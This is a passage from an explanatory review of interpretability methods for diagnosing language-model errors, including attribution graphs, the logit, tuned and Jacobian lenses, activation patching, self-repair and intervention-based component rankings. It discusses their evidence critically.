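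Tan and colleagues therefore built an attribution graph. Its nodes are the hidden states at every position and layer, and each edge's weight is the share of a state's relevance that AttnLRP passes down to a state in an earlier layer. Computing the edges normally takes one backward pass per state. They instead put copies of the text into one batch and traced a different state in each copy, which in one test cut the time for a 252-token text from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. They then dropped the weakest edges and everything with no path to the prediction.

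In the graph for the tonic prompt, "First" and "<<" gain relevance at a similar pace through the early layers. At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtakes that of "First", helped by the words "brackets such as". After that, "First" makes large contributions to the state at the last position in layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" does so only in layers 22 and 24, and the total contribution from "First" is larger.

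This narrows down the point at which the bracket lost to somewhere in the last third of a 28-layer model, but it doesn't explain why more of the contributions came from "First". Nobody tested whether changing these states would reverse the choice, so the graph shows how AttnLRP divides the difference, not what would have prevented the error.

The graphs didn't produce a general classification of failures either. Tan and colleagues grouped 23 of them by how relevance grows from layer to layer, and separately by whether it comes from the context, the first token or the predicting position. The two groupings agreed no better than chance.

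### Why MATH resisted

On MATH, a substantial share of failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one of them, the text so far contains (1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4, and the model has to supply the next digit. The correct digit is 1, since the value is about 1.415, but the model scores 0 higher. No word in the input is evidence for 1 over 0, as "sister" is for "writes". The network has to calculate the digit, and both the right and the wrong result depend on the same two numbers.

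Tan and colleagues blame the coarseness of their graphs, which add up all the entries of a hidden state and so don't show what individual neurons compute. They expect tracing neurons to help. That seems plausible for arithmetic, but they haven't tried it.

In another MATH case, the graph assigned most of the preference to the first token of the text and very little to the reasoning steps. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias that overrode the reasoning. The heatmaps leave out the first token and rescale the rest, so in a case like this they would make the small contributions of the other tokens look like the main cause.

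### Masking the top-ranked words

The best evidence that the scores are faithful comes from a test on 60 randomly chosen failures across the four benchmarks. Tan and colleagues masked input tokens in order of their scores until the wrong token was no longer the model's top choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with an older LRP variant that treats the attention weights as constants, and both methods succeeded every time. Gradient scores took 3.7 tokens and failed in 3.3% of cases.

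So a wrong choice often depends on very few words, and both LRP methods find them. The small gap between the methods suggests that AttnLRP's special treatment of attention matters little here. But the test counts any change in the top choice as a success, even if the new token is also wrong, and it doesn't compare the methods with a random ranking. Tan and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which part of a prompt to reword. This is sensible, but someone still has to check that the new prompt produces the right answer.

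### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues also gave the 0.6B model's IFEval failures to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For most pairs, the larger models ranked the foil above the wrong token. The scores for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all became clearly negative, whereas the instruction's scores had not been negative in the smallest model. In the cases that stayed wrong, the scores looked nearly the same at every size. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons.

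The evidence is weaker than that. A model that prefers the foil has a negative logit difference, and AttnLRP divides that difference among the words, so the scores should become more negative overall in any corrected case. A change concentrated in the instruction would be stronger evidence, but the scores changed in all three parts of the text. The selection also favours the larger models, because the smallest model got every case wrong and some foils may have come from a larger model's own top ten.

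The same approach can follow a single model through training. Tan and colleagues collected IFEval failures from Olmo 3 7B Think at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and examined the same pairs at later checkpoints. The average logit difference fell steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mainly for the request and the answer so far, while the scores for the instruction declined more evenly. Training on preferences between answers then pushed all three parts further towards the foil, and the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. Because these cases were all errors at the first checkpoint, some improvement was to be expected at any later one.

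### What the choice of foil does

To see how much the explanations depend on the foil, Tan and colleagues tried three more foils in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.51 of the ten words with the highest positive scores stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that the explanations are stable.

The overlap figure covers only the high positive scores, the half of the explanation that should change least with a new foil. As with contrastive gradient × input, a new foil leaves the target's part of each score unchanged, and high positive scores mostly reflect that part. The foil has more influence on the negative scores, which mark the words that should have led to the right answer. A diagnosis of underweighting is about those words.

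The choice of foil could matter a lot in the tonic prompt. The user wanted the keyword "brand" before each name, so the answer could just as well have started with "Brand" as with "<<". If "Brand" were the foil, the negative scores would presumably go to "keyword" and "brand" instead of "brackets", and we would conclude that the model had neglected a different part of the request. The comma is simpler, because a ban on commas counts against the comma whatever the foil is.

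Some tokens lead to a wrong answer without being mistakes in themselves. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three school mathematics problems that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong after choosing a very common token. In one of them, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. "Invited" was already among the top three candidates to follow "friends". Weakening a direction in the hidden state that favours frequent tokens moved "invited" to first place, and the model then counted the host and reached the right answer.

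"Invited" would pass the recovery rule as a foil for the comma. But part of the comma's advantage seems to come from how common commas are in general, which scores for input words can't show. We can't tell from three illustrative cases how often frequency determines such a choice.

### The correct token against its strongest rival

One can also let the model supply the foil. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, define the truth margin as

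truth margin = logit of the correct token − highest logit of any other token.

They measured it at each layer by applying the output head there (the logit lens), in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The table shows how well several signals separate right answers from wrong ones on one benchmark of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

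| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer given | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Truth margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The truth margin beats the model's own confidence, but the comparison is uneven because computing the margin requires the correct answer. This also means the margin can't be used to detect errors when the answer is unknown. For a measure that uses the correct answer, 0.72 is surprisingly low. At the last layer, a positive margin means that the correct token is the model's top choice, which should separate right from wrong almost perfectly on yes/no questions. The figures must therefore come from an earlier layer, or from answers that differ from the top first token.

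The margin is also harder to use as an explanation because the rival can change from one layer or picture to the next. A shrinking margin may mean that the correct token's score fell or that a new rival's score rose. For open-ended questions, Mann and colleagues compare only the first content word of the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words looks like an error.

A wrong token's lead can be much smaller in the final logits than at an earlier layer. In one of their examples, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar and answered "No" with a probability of 0.546, although the correct answer was "Yes". Its attention was sharply focused on the dog, which many people would take as a sign of reliability. If "Yes" had nearly all the remaining probability, "No" led by only about 0.2 in the final logits, and Tan and colleagues' threshold would have excluded the case,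 even though "No" led by 9.57 at layer 14 of 18.

### Errors that don't fit one token

The recovery rule selects failures that changing a single token can fix. A forbidden comma fits this well, but a flawed plan or a proof that starts from the wrong idea usually doesn't. The finding that input scores are often sufficient therefore applies to about a fifth of the failures, probably the ones that suit the method best.

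Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, examined how often one token triggers a failure in mathematics. After every token of a solution, they let the model finish the text 64 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. A cliff token is one at which this success rate falls by more than

0.1 + 1.645 × standard error of the drop.

In one solution, Llama 3.1 8B factorised 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13. The second 7 should have been a 3, and it was a cliff token.

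Such tokens do trigger failures. When Llama 3.1 8B resumed its failed solutions to school mathematics problems just before the first cliff token, 60% of new attempts succeeded, compared with 23% when it resumed just after. But of 358 solutions with a cliff token from seven models, 47.2% had more than one, and 32.4% still reached the right answer. In one competition problem, the success rate dropped at two tokens, neither of which was the visible arithmetic error, and recovered after the model wrote "But wait". A reader who looks for the first visible mistake, as Tan and colleagues' four models did, could easily pick a token other than the one that lowered the chance of success.

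Other failures had no trigger. In 52.5% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate never reached 0.18, so it couldn't fall far enough for any token to count as a trigger. Because Ko and colleagues sampled the models' tokens at random, many triggers (53% for Llama 3.1 8B and 18% for Qwen3 8B) weren't the model's top choice. In those cases the model didn't prefer the wrong token, so there is no preference to explain. Tan and colleagues avoid this by always taking the top choice, but many deployed models sample.

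Long reasoning creates another problem, because the answer then depends mostly on text the model wrote. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to explain Qwen3 8B's correct answers on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of the relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. Tan and colleagues turned off the models' separate reasoning stage on every benchmark except GAIA2, so the traces from the other benchmarks are simpler but less like those of current reasoning models.

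To fix this, Pan and colleagues first trace the answer back to the reasoning, then trace the most important reasoning tokens back to the input. They treat a whole span of tokens as one target, which makes the method more than 130 times as fast as existing ones. The method measures how much of each token's vector reaches the span and doesn't use a foil, so it can show which facts an answer drew on but not why the model chose that answer over another.

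### Invented elements on web pages

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a common mistake in which an agent tries to use a button or search box that the web page doesn't have. They ran Qwen2.5 7B on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at every step. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. In one episode, the agent had to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site and tried to type into a search field that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop". Invented names such as "Search" and "Find" were typical.

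A linear classifier could predict an invented action with an AUROC of 0.80 from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. When the agent writes "Search", it may only be carrying out a plan formed earlier. In that case, a contrastive score for that token would explain the plan's wording more than its origin.

Aghzal and colleagues could change whether the model's action was valid without explaining why the model chose it. When they shifted the hidden state along a direction taken from such a classifier, 85% of the invented actions became valid and 7% of the valid ones became invented. The test set was small (the percentages fit 35 of 41 invented actions and 9 of 129 valid ones). The same shift repaired only 58% of invented actions when the prompt listed the actions by number instead of in JSON format, so the direction partly reflects the prompt's layout.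 Adjusting attention heads and feed-forward blocks repaired at most 8.9% of invented actions.

They also had no natural foil. Any action on the list could be a reasonable alternative, and two steps from different websites have too little in common to form a minimal pair. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make pairs by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen and rerunning the step. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these runs. After one further step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs just 28% of the time.

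The relevant input also differed from case to case. Adding noise to the list of actions changed the agent's choice when the chosen element appeared only in that list. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could copy the name from its history.

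## Readouts from earlier layers and tests by intervention

An attribution graph like the one for the tonic prompt doesn't show what would have prevented the error. To investigate further, researchers can apply the output head to the states of earlier layers and see at which layer the target's score overtakes the foil's. They can also change a state, rerun the remaining layers and see whether the choice changes. Reading earlier layers takes little compute, but the results are hard to interpret without such interventions.

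### The logit lens

The logit lens, the readout from earlier layers on which TDD builds, dates from a 2020 post by a blogger known as nostalgebraist. Its formula is

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the hidden state at some layer, norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. At the last layer this is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer it is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

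*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on such methods, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens gives vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" at the lower layers. "Spider" and "legs" appear among the top tokens after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

Training fits the output head only to final states, so applying it to earlier states doesn't necessarily show how the model's choice develops. Earlier layers may store a concept along a different direction from the one the head uses. We can see the effect by adding a third coordinate to the toy model and leaving out normalisation. Suppose the state after "The author often" is (2, 0, 1) halfway through the network, where the third coordinate temporarily stores "the subject is singular". A later layer moves this value to the second coordinate, so the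 final state is (2, 1, 0). The unembedding vectors are (1, 1, 0) for "writes" and (1, 0, 0) for "write".

At the final state, "writes" leads by 1. At the halfway state, both verbs get a logit of 2, so the lens shows no preference, although the model already has the information that will determine the choice. The lens can also rank a word first that makes no sense in context. If the vector for "table" were (0, 1, 3), "table" would come first at the halfway state with a logit of 3 and last at the final state with a logit of 1.

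Real models have both problems. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the readouts make no sense before layer 21. Even where the lens seems to work, the direction that represents a feature can change from layer to layer, which the paper calls representational drift. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the lens also fails for OPT and that its readouts favour certain tokens.

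LogAt's layer curves for RoBERTa have the same weakness, since they also come from applying the head at every layer. The target's match with the evidence grows in the higher layers, but this may be partly because the states are approaching a form the head can decode.

### From the tuned lens to the Jacobian lens

The 2023 paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix and a constant vector for each layer to translate the layer's state before it goes to the output head. Training adjusts them so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The translation can therefore rely on anything in the state that correlates with the final prediction, even if the model hasn't computed that prediction yet.

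*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) found this problem in Anthropic's Claude models. On a prompt that requires thinking of Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, displacing "Mars". In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector.

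They propose the Jacobian lens instead. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change, like the one behind the Jacobian Scopes. For every layer, they calculate how a small change in the state at position t would change the final states at t and at all later positions. They then average over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final state at t′) / ∂(this layer's state at t), over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t,

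Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this readout is the logit lens. In the toy model, J turns a state (a, b, c) into (a, b + c, 0), because the later layer moves the third coordinate into the second. Applying J to the halfway state gives (2, 1, 0), so "writes" leads by 1, as in the final prediction. The correction is exact here only because the toy layer is linear. In a real network, the effect of a small change depends on the text, and averaging over texts keeps the effects that most texts have in common.

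The average also covers later positions, so the lens isn't limited to the next token. A high score for "spider" means the state contains something that generally makes the model more likely to write "spider", either next or later. On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar.

### Reading and swapping concepts

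Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, Claude had to work out a known concept that was neither in the text nor the next token. The Jacobian lens found these concepts most reliably in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively greater depths. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

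A concept can be readable without having any effect, so they also edited the states. Every token has a lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W · J. To swap "spider" for "ant", they express part of the state as an amount a of the "spider" vector plus an amount b of the "ant" vector, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state alone. The state then moves by

(a − b) × (vector for "ant" − vector for "spider").

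This contrastive edit moves the state along the difference between two tokens' lens vectors, much as a logit difference measures a state along the difference between two unembedding vectors.

After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, when a random concept from the same category replaced the original, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test required the same swap, such as China for France, to work for several questions, including the country's capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts, especially number words, that had barely appeared in the lens before the swap.

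The "spider" vector might contain a little of the answer "8". A test of this possibility compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which is hard to explain if that swap worked only through a trace of the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part that a few lens vectors could reconstruct and a remainder. The first part usually accounted for only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. This is good evidence that the lens picks up something these models use to answer multi-step questions.

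### A replication and a failure

Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public review, and the researcher, with two colleagues, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on only 25 short texts and found broadly the same phenomena. They also noticed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. When they weakened these tokens' directions, the model got worse at identifying the kind of text it was given. The reviewer considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

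A test on GPT-2 had the opposite result. On 60 prompts, it measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model would predict next. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the Jacobian lens did not do better than the logit lens at any of 11 layers. In GPT-2 medium (355 million), it did better at one of 23, by a single place in median rank. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the predicted token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

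These results conflict less than they seem, because the GPT-2 test measured next-token prediction, while the original experiments measured recovery of unspoken concepts. In Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage, since a lens that ranks "spider" first can't also rank "eight" first. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, also distinguishes estimating the next token from measuring influence on the model's outputs.

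The second part of the GPT-2 test, which is harder to dismiss, covered the tokens one to five places further on. The Jacobian lens again did worse, although a lens that includes later positions might be expected to predict these tokens well. In the medium model, the gap tended to widen with distance. One can reply that the next five words are mostly ordinary filler, and that the lens shows what a state could lead the model to say in many contexts, not what it will say in this one. Still, the result counts against describing the lens as a forecast of upcoming text.

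The decisive test would be to look for unspoken concepts and then swap them, but nobody seems to have run it on GPT-2. The test may be impossible on such small models if they can't answer two-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the structure they found in Claude.

### Target and foil at every layer

The obvious way to follow a choice through the network is to compute the logit difference with the logit lens at each layer:

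difference at a layer = norm(h) · (u(target) − u(foil)).

At the last layer, this readout is the model's actual logit difference. At earlier layers, a value near zero can mean that the model hasn't yet extracted the evidence or that it has stored the evidence in a form the head can't decode. Sizes are also hard to compare between layers, because normalisation rescales each state. An earlier readout can differ greatly from the final difference. For example, PaliGemma's wrong "No" about the dog's collar lost nearly all its lead after layer 14.

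In GPT-2, the logit lens also favours common tokens. The model's final normalisation ends by adding a constant vector, which gives every token a fixed bonus whatever the state contains. In the GPT-2 test, this bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the right token's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of the logit lens's apparent success there came from favouring common tokens. The difference between a target's bonus and a foil's moves the whole curve up or down by the same amount. If "write" has the larger bonus, "writes" will seem to overtake it later than it would without the bonus.

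Replacing h with J · h corrects the coordinates on average, but the scores then also count effects on later positions. "Write" might score high because the model could use the word two sentences later. To explain a choice at one position, it makes more sense to count only the effects on that position. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a variant and describe it as closer in spirit to the logit lens.

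The average itself is harder to solve. "Writes" is correct because of the subject of this sentence, but an average over 1,000 unrelated texts keeps only what a direction does in general. Newer versions of the lens partly address this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the J++-lens, which sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters and averages a separate Jacobian for each. *U-Space* (2026) compares the original lens with the R-Lens, which uses the same texts but calculates the backward pass differently.

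If only one prompt matters, one can leave out the average. Multiplying u(target) − u(foil) by that prompt's own Jacobian gives the contrastive gradient at that layer, apart from normalisation. Like other gradient methods, this is sensitive to context and applies only to small changes.

### What a state contains and what the model uses

A readout, however well corrected, shows what a hidden state contains. To find out whether the model uses that information, we have to change the state. Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They then take the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copy it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer. The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the copied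 state, but the model now answers "Paris".

Gurnee and colleagues show that a model can use a readable concept for one task and not for another. They gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. The language's name appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in four tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The experiment covered only eight passages, but the tasks differed sharply.

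Claude seems to use grammatical number when continuing a text even if the property's name rarely appears in the lens. In another experiment, Claude read a passage that called for words of a certain grammatical number. The name of the property appeared in the lens at few or no positions when Claude only had to give the next word, but at several when it was asked for the property. Its word choices were correct either way. So a flat curve for "plural" doesn't show that the model is ignoring number. LogAt did find the evidence words in RoBERTa using the score for "plural", but that was a different readout on a much smaller model of another type.

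In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active Jacobian lens directions at every position over a wide band of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance at judging whether sentences are acceptable English barely declined. The lens may therefore be poorly suited to explaining why a model chooses "writes" over "write", even if it works well for the spider example.

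Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, combine a readout with patching to study how models choose between writing systems. When Llama 3.1 8B converts words from the Malayalam script into Arabic, Cyrillic or other scripts, the logit lens often shows pieces of the word in Latin letters in the last ten layers, before the model writes the target script. They then looked for attention heads that determine the script, using a logit difference between two groups of tokens:

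script margin = log (sum of e^z over non-Latin tokens) − log (sum of e^z over Latin tokens).

The log of the ratio between two token groups' total probabilities extends the comparison of one target with one foil to thousands of each. Copying the outputs of five attention heads from a run on Hindi in its native script into a run on Hindi in Latin letters switched the output script in 36% of cases when done for the first token only, and in all cases when done throughout. Copying the outputs of five random heads had no such effect. In the opposite direction, no small group of heads was found to be responsible for Latin script.

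The two script experiments support different claims. Patching shows that a few heads help choose the script, but it doesn't show that the model needs the Latin spelling as an intermediate step. Testing for that step would require replacing the Latin form midway through a conversion and checking whether the output changes to match, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "spider" and "ant".

### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

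The same distinction between reading and intervening applies to a single component, such as an attention head. Its direct effect on the logit difference is the amount that direct logit attribution credits to it. Its total effect is how far the difference falls if we remove the component and let all later layers run again:

total effect = direct effect + effect through later components.

An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Component A adds 2 to the lead of "writes" over "write". A later component, B, reads A's output and subtracts half of it.

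| Component | Contribution, full model | Contribution without A |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 |
| All others | +1 | +1 |
| Logit difference | 2 | 1 |

A's direct effect is 2, but removing A lowers the difference by only 1. From the removal alone, B appears to have compensated for the loss.

McGrath and colleagues described such compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), and Rushing and Nanda studied it further in 2024. Because of it, a removal test can underestimate a component's contribution. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) drew attention to the opposite risk, that attribution can overestimate a contribution. Components sometimes delete what an earlier component wrote to the residual stream. If B deleted all of A's output, direct logit attribution would give A a score of +2 and B a score of −2, though the two together contribute nothing. B would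 appear to favour "write", when it only deletes A's output.

More recent work suggests that much of this compensation is not a reaction to damage at all. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the most systematic earlier study had concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They propose one. A later unit's response to a change in the signal from an earlier component follows a straight line,

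response = own part + slope × dose,

and the slope is the same whether or not anyone has removed anything. B in the example behaves like this, with a slope of −0.5. It doesn't detect that A is missing; it has less to subtract. On a task that requires judging facts, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined in four models (Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral) fit the line.

The other 13 directions don't fit, and a single task is a narrow basis for a general theory. If the account holds, two removal experiments can disagree without either being wrong, because replacing a component's output with zeros, its average or its value from another prompt disturbs the model by different amounts. The counterweights would also be visible in an ordinary run, as late components with negative scores.

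Compensation also occurs in models that make predictions from tables of data. In *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), skipping, repeating or swapping layers sometimes hurt performance straight away but barely affected the final result. In one model, TabPFN 2.5, performance typically didn't recover when the change was in an early layer.

### Correct counts that lose in the last layers

Late components with negative scores are central to a recent explanation of language models' well-known difficulty with counting letters. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and most models did little better. Qwen2.5 3B almost always answered 1.

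The models seem to have the relevant information. Linear classifiers could read the letter's count from the state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even for words they hadn't seen in training. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, but the count was still often readable. It was also readable when the model's answer was wrong.

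To find out where the right answer loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each block and measured

gap = p(the model's answer) − p(correct answer).

The gap grew sharply in the last layers. The table shows how many percentage points each block added to it, on average, in examples the model got wrong.

| Block | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, second-last layer | 4 | about 0 |
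| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and that late components then suppress it. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because a gap between two probabilities can grow when both rise, as with TDD's scores for "lucky". If the last layer raised "1" from 0.05 to 0.50 and "2" from 0.04 to 0.40, the gap would grow from 0.01 to 0.10 without any suppression of "2". They use a logit difference in their patching experiments, and plotting it layer by layer would separate real suppression from this effect. They also chose examples in which the model's answer was wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the last layer.

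The classifiers don't show that the model computed an answer, either. Datta and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each letter, and a state that records how a word is spelled would let all of them succeed. The model could encode the spelling of "apple" without turning it into a preference for the token "2".

Their patching results give their conclusion some independent support. They copied states from a prompt into an altered version with a different word or letter, and measured how much of the preference for the original answer came back. Copying the state of one attention head in Qwen's last layer weakened that preference further, by 10 to 15%, which fits a suppressing role. They found no head that specialises in carrying the letter information to the end of the prompt. They haven't tested whether adjusting the late components makes the models count better, the experiment that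 would best support their conclusion.

### Ranking components by intervention

Removing components one at a time has the same weakness as removing words one at a time: it misses those that can substitute for each other. A complete test would try every subset, but n components have 2ⁿ subsets.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a ranking by gradient descent instead. They start with two prompts that call for different next tokens, the target and the foil. At each training step, they draw a random number k, keep roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged, and blend the others with their values from the second prompt. They then adjust the scores so that the model still prefers the target. Because k varies, they get a single ranking in which each smaller set of components sits inside the next larger one, like the Russian dolls the method is named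 after.

They evaluated it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B and tasks such as finding the indirect object and simple arithmetic. The benchmark keeps a method's top k components, replaces all others with their values from the second prompt, and calculates

faithfulness(k) = (difference with k kept − difference with none kept) / (difference with all kept − difference with none kept),

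where each difference is the target's logit minus the foil's. The final score is the area under this curve as k grows. On the leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on average and the runner-up 1.95.

Keeping the whole model gives a faithfulness of exactly 1, but a method can score higher by leaving out components that lower the difference between target and foil. Suppose the difference is 2 with all components kept and −2 with none. If a method keeps only components that raise the difference, the difference might reach 10, and the faithfulness is then 12/4 = 3. A high score therefore shows that the method finds components with a causal effect on the choice, but together they favour the target far more strongly than the full model does.

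Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and also note that large sets of components dominate the area, and that even a random ranking gets about 0.25. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which records how often the target still scores above the foil and gives small sets more weight. On this measure, their method is either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component, so its lead is much smaller than 5.6 to 1.95.

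In the same comparison, AttnLRP, which takes less compute and needs no interventions, ranked whole components much as Matryoshka attribution did. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with it mainly about feed-forward blocks and hardly at all about attention heads. This is consistent with the squaring neuron example, where the answer depended on how each method handled the nonlinearity.

Arora and colleagues score individual neurons at each token position in an extended version of the benchmark, which includes four tasks on subject–verb agreement. A high score for a neuron at "sister" shows that the choice of verb depends on what the model computes there, but the neuron may be responding to something other than the word "sister".
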